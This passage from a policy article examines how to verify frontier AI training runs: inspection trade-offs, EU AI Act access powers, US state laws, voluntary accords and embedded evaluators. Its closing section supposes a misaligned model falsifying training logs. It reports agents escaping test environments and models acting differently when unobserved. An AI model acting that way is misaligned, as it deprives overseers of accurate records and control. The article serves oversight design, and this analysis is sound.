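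A verifier of AI training faces a similar choice. The figure of 294 segments can be calculated only after someone decides to accept a 5 per cent chance of missing a run in which 1 per cent of the segments are false.

The article describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and allow monitoring. It mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Inspectors who study a cluster's chips, connections, use and network traffic to check a run could also learn how quickly the other country can expand its computing power and how its best laboratory works. If the two sides limit what inspectors see, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand more inspections. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect forbidden runs, but also helps them infer secrets from harmless-looking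 reports, including ones they stored years earlier.

How serious this is depends on the technology. The article cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from ordinary industry, with fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A training cluster falls between the two. It is large and uses a lot of power, but the same machines may do commercial, scientific and military work.

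The article proposes designing monitoring so that both sides can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side can check what the inspectors collected and kept. But according to the article, nobody knows whether this would work against a state.

Designs like the shared data centre partly answer the objection. A weekly "match" or "no match" reveals at most 104 bits in two years, whereas the invented company's weights contain 1.6 trillion bits, so a verifier could not reconstruct the model from the answers. The timing of declarations is harder to hide, because if the company must declare every large run, its declarations show how often it trains new models. Reporting once a quarter would hide some of the schedule but would also delay the warning a rival receives.

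Supporters of verification draw a more hopeful lesson from arms control. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification would let both countries pace automated AI development without naively trusting each other. Amodo builds prototype verification systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles made agreements such as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. However, that treaty came 24 years after the failed talks of 1963.

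This problem is easier for a domestic regulator, which has no military use for what it learns, but the regulator can still leak secrets and companies can still object.

### What governments can demand

The table lists the main laws and pledges as they stood in December 2026.

| Law or pledge | Status | Does it reach training records? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers in force since August 2026 | Yes, where the Commission needs them to judge compliance |
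| California's SB 53 | In force | Not directly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not directly |
| Illinois's audits | Start in 2028 | Possibly, depending on the auditors' access |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only if a company shows them to its auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary, at an early stage | Yes, as far as the company allows |

The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can demand the documentation that the AI Act requires, and any other information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying, under its *Article 91*. A company remains responsible for false or incomplete answers even if its lawyers supply them. If the information is insufficient, the Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, or the Commission to appoint independent experts to do so.

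Another European Commission regulation specifies what access the Commission may request, including source code, weights, internal access and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

These powers would cover the invented company if it offered its model in the EU. The Commission could ask for the company's compute figures, because the Act sets extra duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It could also ask for the provenance log, because developers must publish a summary of their training data. It would probably find it harder to justify requesting the grader inputs, because the Act sets no specific duty about graders for a model of this size. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model were above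 the threshold, because the company would then have to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The Commission also cannot obtain a record that nobody made. The Act requires developers to document how they trained a model, but it does not require them to save the checkpoints, hashes and grader inputs that a verifier would need to repeat the work.

It is also unclear whether the Act applies before a model's release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the records of a run might stay out of reach until the developer releases the model. Some legal experts doubt that the Act covers even the Hugging Face incident.

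The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it has few people to decide when that is necessary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office is already using its powers, however. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the office had learned of some cases from the press.

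American state laws rely more on publication and reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and California also protects whistleblowers. Investigators who suspect a violation could seek training records through the courts, but neither law requires developers to keep records that would let an outsider replay the training. Illinois's audits could go further, since an auditor checking a promise about training needs evidence of what happened during training.

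### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). A company could arguably comply by hiring an auditor who reads its internal reports but not its training logs.

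Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside an AI company, could see much more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models in training, follow decisions and talk to staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised similar access. Someone with that access could read the few dozen random grader inputs needed to catch an error like the one that affected Claude Mythos Preview. No law on the list gives outsiders such routine access.

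The weakness is that the company controls the arrangement. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report findings. It is also paying Accenture for the work, although it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. More than 100 researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators without significant other business with AI companies, but Accenture already has a separate partnership with Anthropic to promote its AI tools in business, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

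Existing evaluators have little bargaining power. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to examine Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. According to the voluntary standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A verifier who had to repeat training segments could do very little in four days.

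Accounts differ on whether the EU already requires outside testing. ECO quotes Virkkunen calling it an obligation for very capable models, while NPR describes it as a recommendation. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, and its recitals mention both internal and external testing, which fits NPR's account better.

### Which methods are ready

Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately, according to MIRI. Developers could also start hashing their logs and depositing the hashes with a third party today. These methods depend more on agreement and staff than on research.

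Confidential computing is available on chips that companies already use, but *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current versions as generally unsuitable for large-scale training or for running frontier models with several terabytes of weights. The invented company's finished weights would fit in the 640 GB of memory on a server with eight H100s, but a 1.2 TB training checkpoint would not.

Several other methods exist as prototypes, and most of them check a finished model's replies. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that checks replies by recomputing them, even though results differ slightly between runs. Real-time zero-knowledge proofs for frontier models look increasingly plausible in the coming years. Power readings are coarse, so a verifier can learn less from them, but this may make them more acceptable to a rival state.

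Methods for verifying training are further behind. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that regulators have to rely on developers' own reports of training compute because there is no technical way to verify training. Exact replay has worked on a 1.6-billion-parameter model, but only because its developers designed the training run for it. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computation if they introduced them today, but could after five years of serious effort.

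*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is accompanied by a reply to a reader that suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. This is probably the most practical order for a treaty. But in the meantime, a verifier checking a claim about how a company trained its model, such as what the graders saw, would have to depend on the developer's logs and on whoever has access to them.

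### When the model helps write its own record

AI systems now write much of the code that leading developers use, including code for training new models. Some of this code filters data, sends answers to graders, or keeps the log, and so produces the evidence that a verifier relies on. If the invented company's previous model wrote this code, then it helped produce the record used to examine a closely related model.

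Ordinary mistakes are probably the most common problem. For example, a coding agent might misunderstand the rule about hiding the chain of thought and remove the reasoning from the log but not from what the grader receives. If it then writes a test that checks only the log, the test will pass. A human engineer could make the same mistake, but a colleague writing the test separately might understand the rule differently. A second copy of the same model is more likely than a colleague to repeat the misunderstanding.

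A misaligned model might also deliberately falsify the record, for instance by leaving a data source out of the log. This risk is hypothetical for training records, but developers do not always know what their agents are doing, a point ECO quotes Virkkunen making about the companies whose agents escaped from their test environments. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them when the models think nobody is watching.

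AI-written code also weakens the evidence that people can provide. If one agent wrote the grading program and another approved it, there may be no employee who can explain it to the verifier or who knows enough to blow the whistle on a flaw.

A company's agents cannot easily alter an outside power meter or a hash that a third party already holds, but they could mislabel jobs in the compute ledger, especially if AI systems sort the jobs, as Dean and Larsen propose. Re-execution can expose a false log, but it will reproduce any flaw in the training code.

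The company can reduce the problem by recording which model wrote each change, keeping the logging and grading code short, and having people read all of it. If agents make 20,000 changes to the training code in a year and 1 per cent affect logging or grading, one engineer reviewing ten changes a day could read those 200 in four working weeks. The agents should also have no access to the machine that sends the nightly hash to the verifier.

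The verifier will probably use AI to read the logs too, because no team of people could read all of them. If it uses the developer's model, that model may be reviewing its own work. A model from another company is a better choice, although models that learned from similar text may overlook the same things. The verifier can test any reviewer by adding false entries to a copy of the log. If the reviewer misses 4 out of 20, it probably also misses a similar share of real errors of the same kind.
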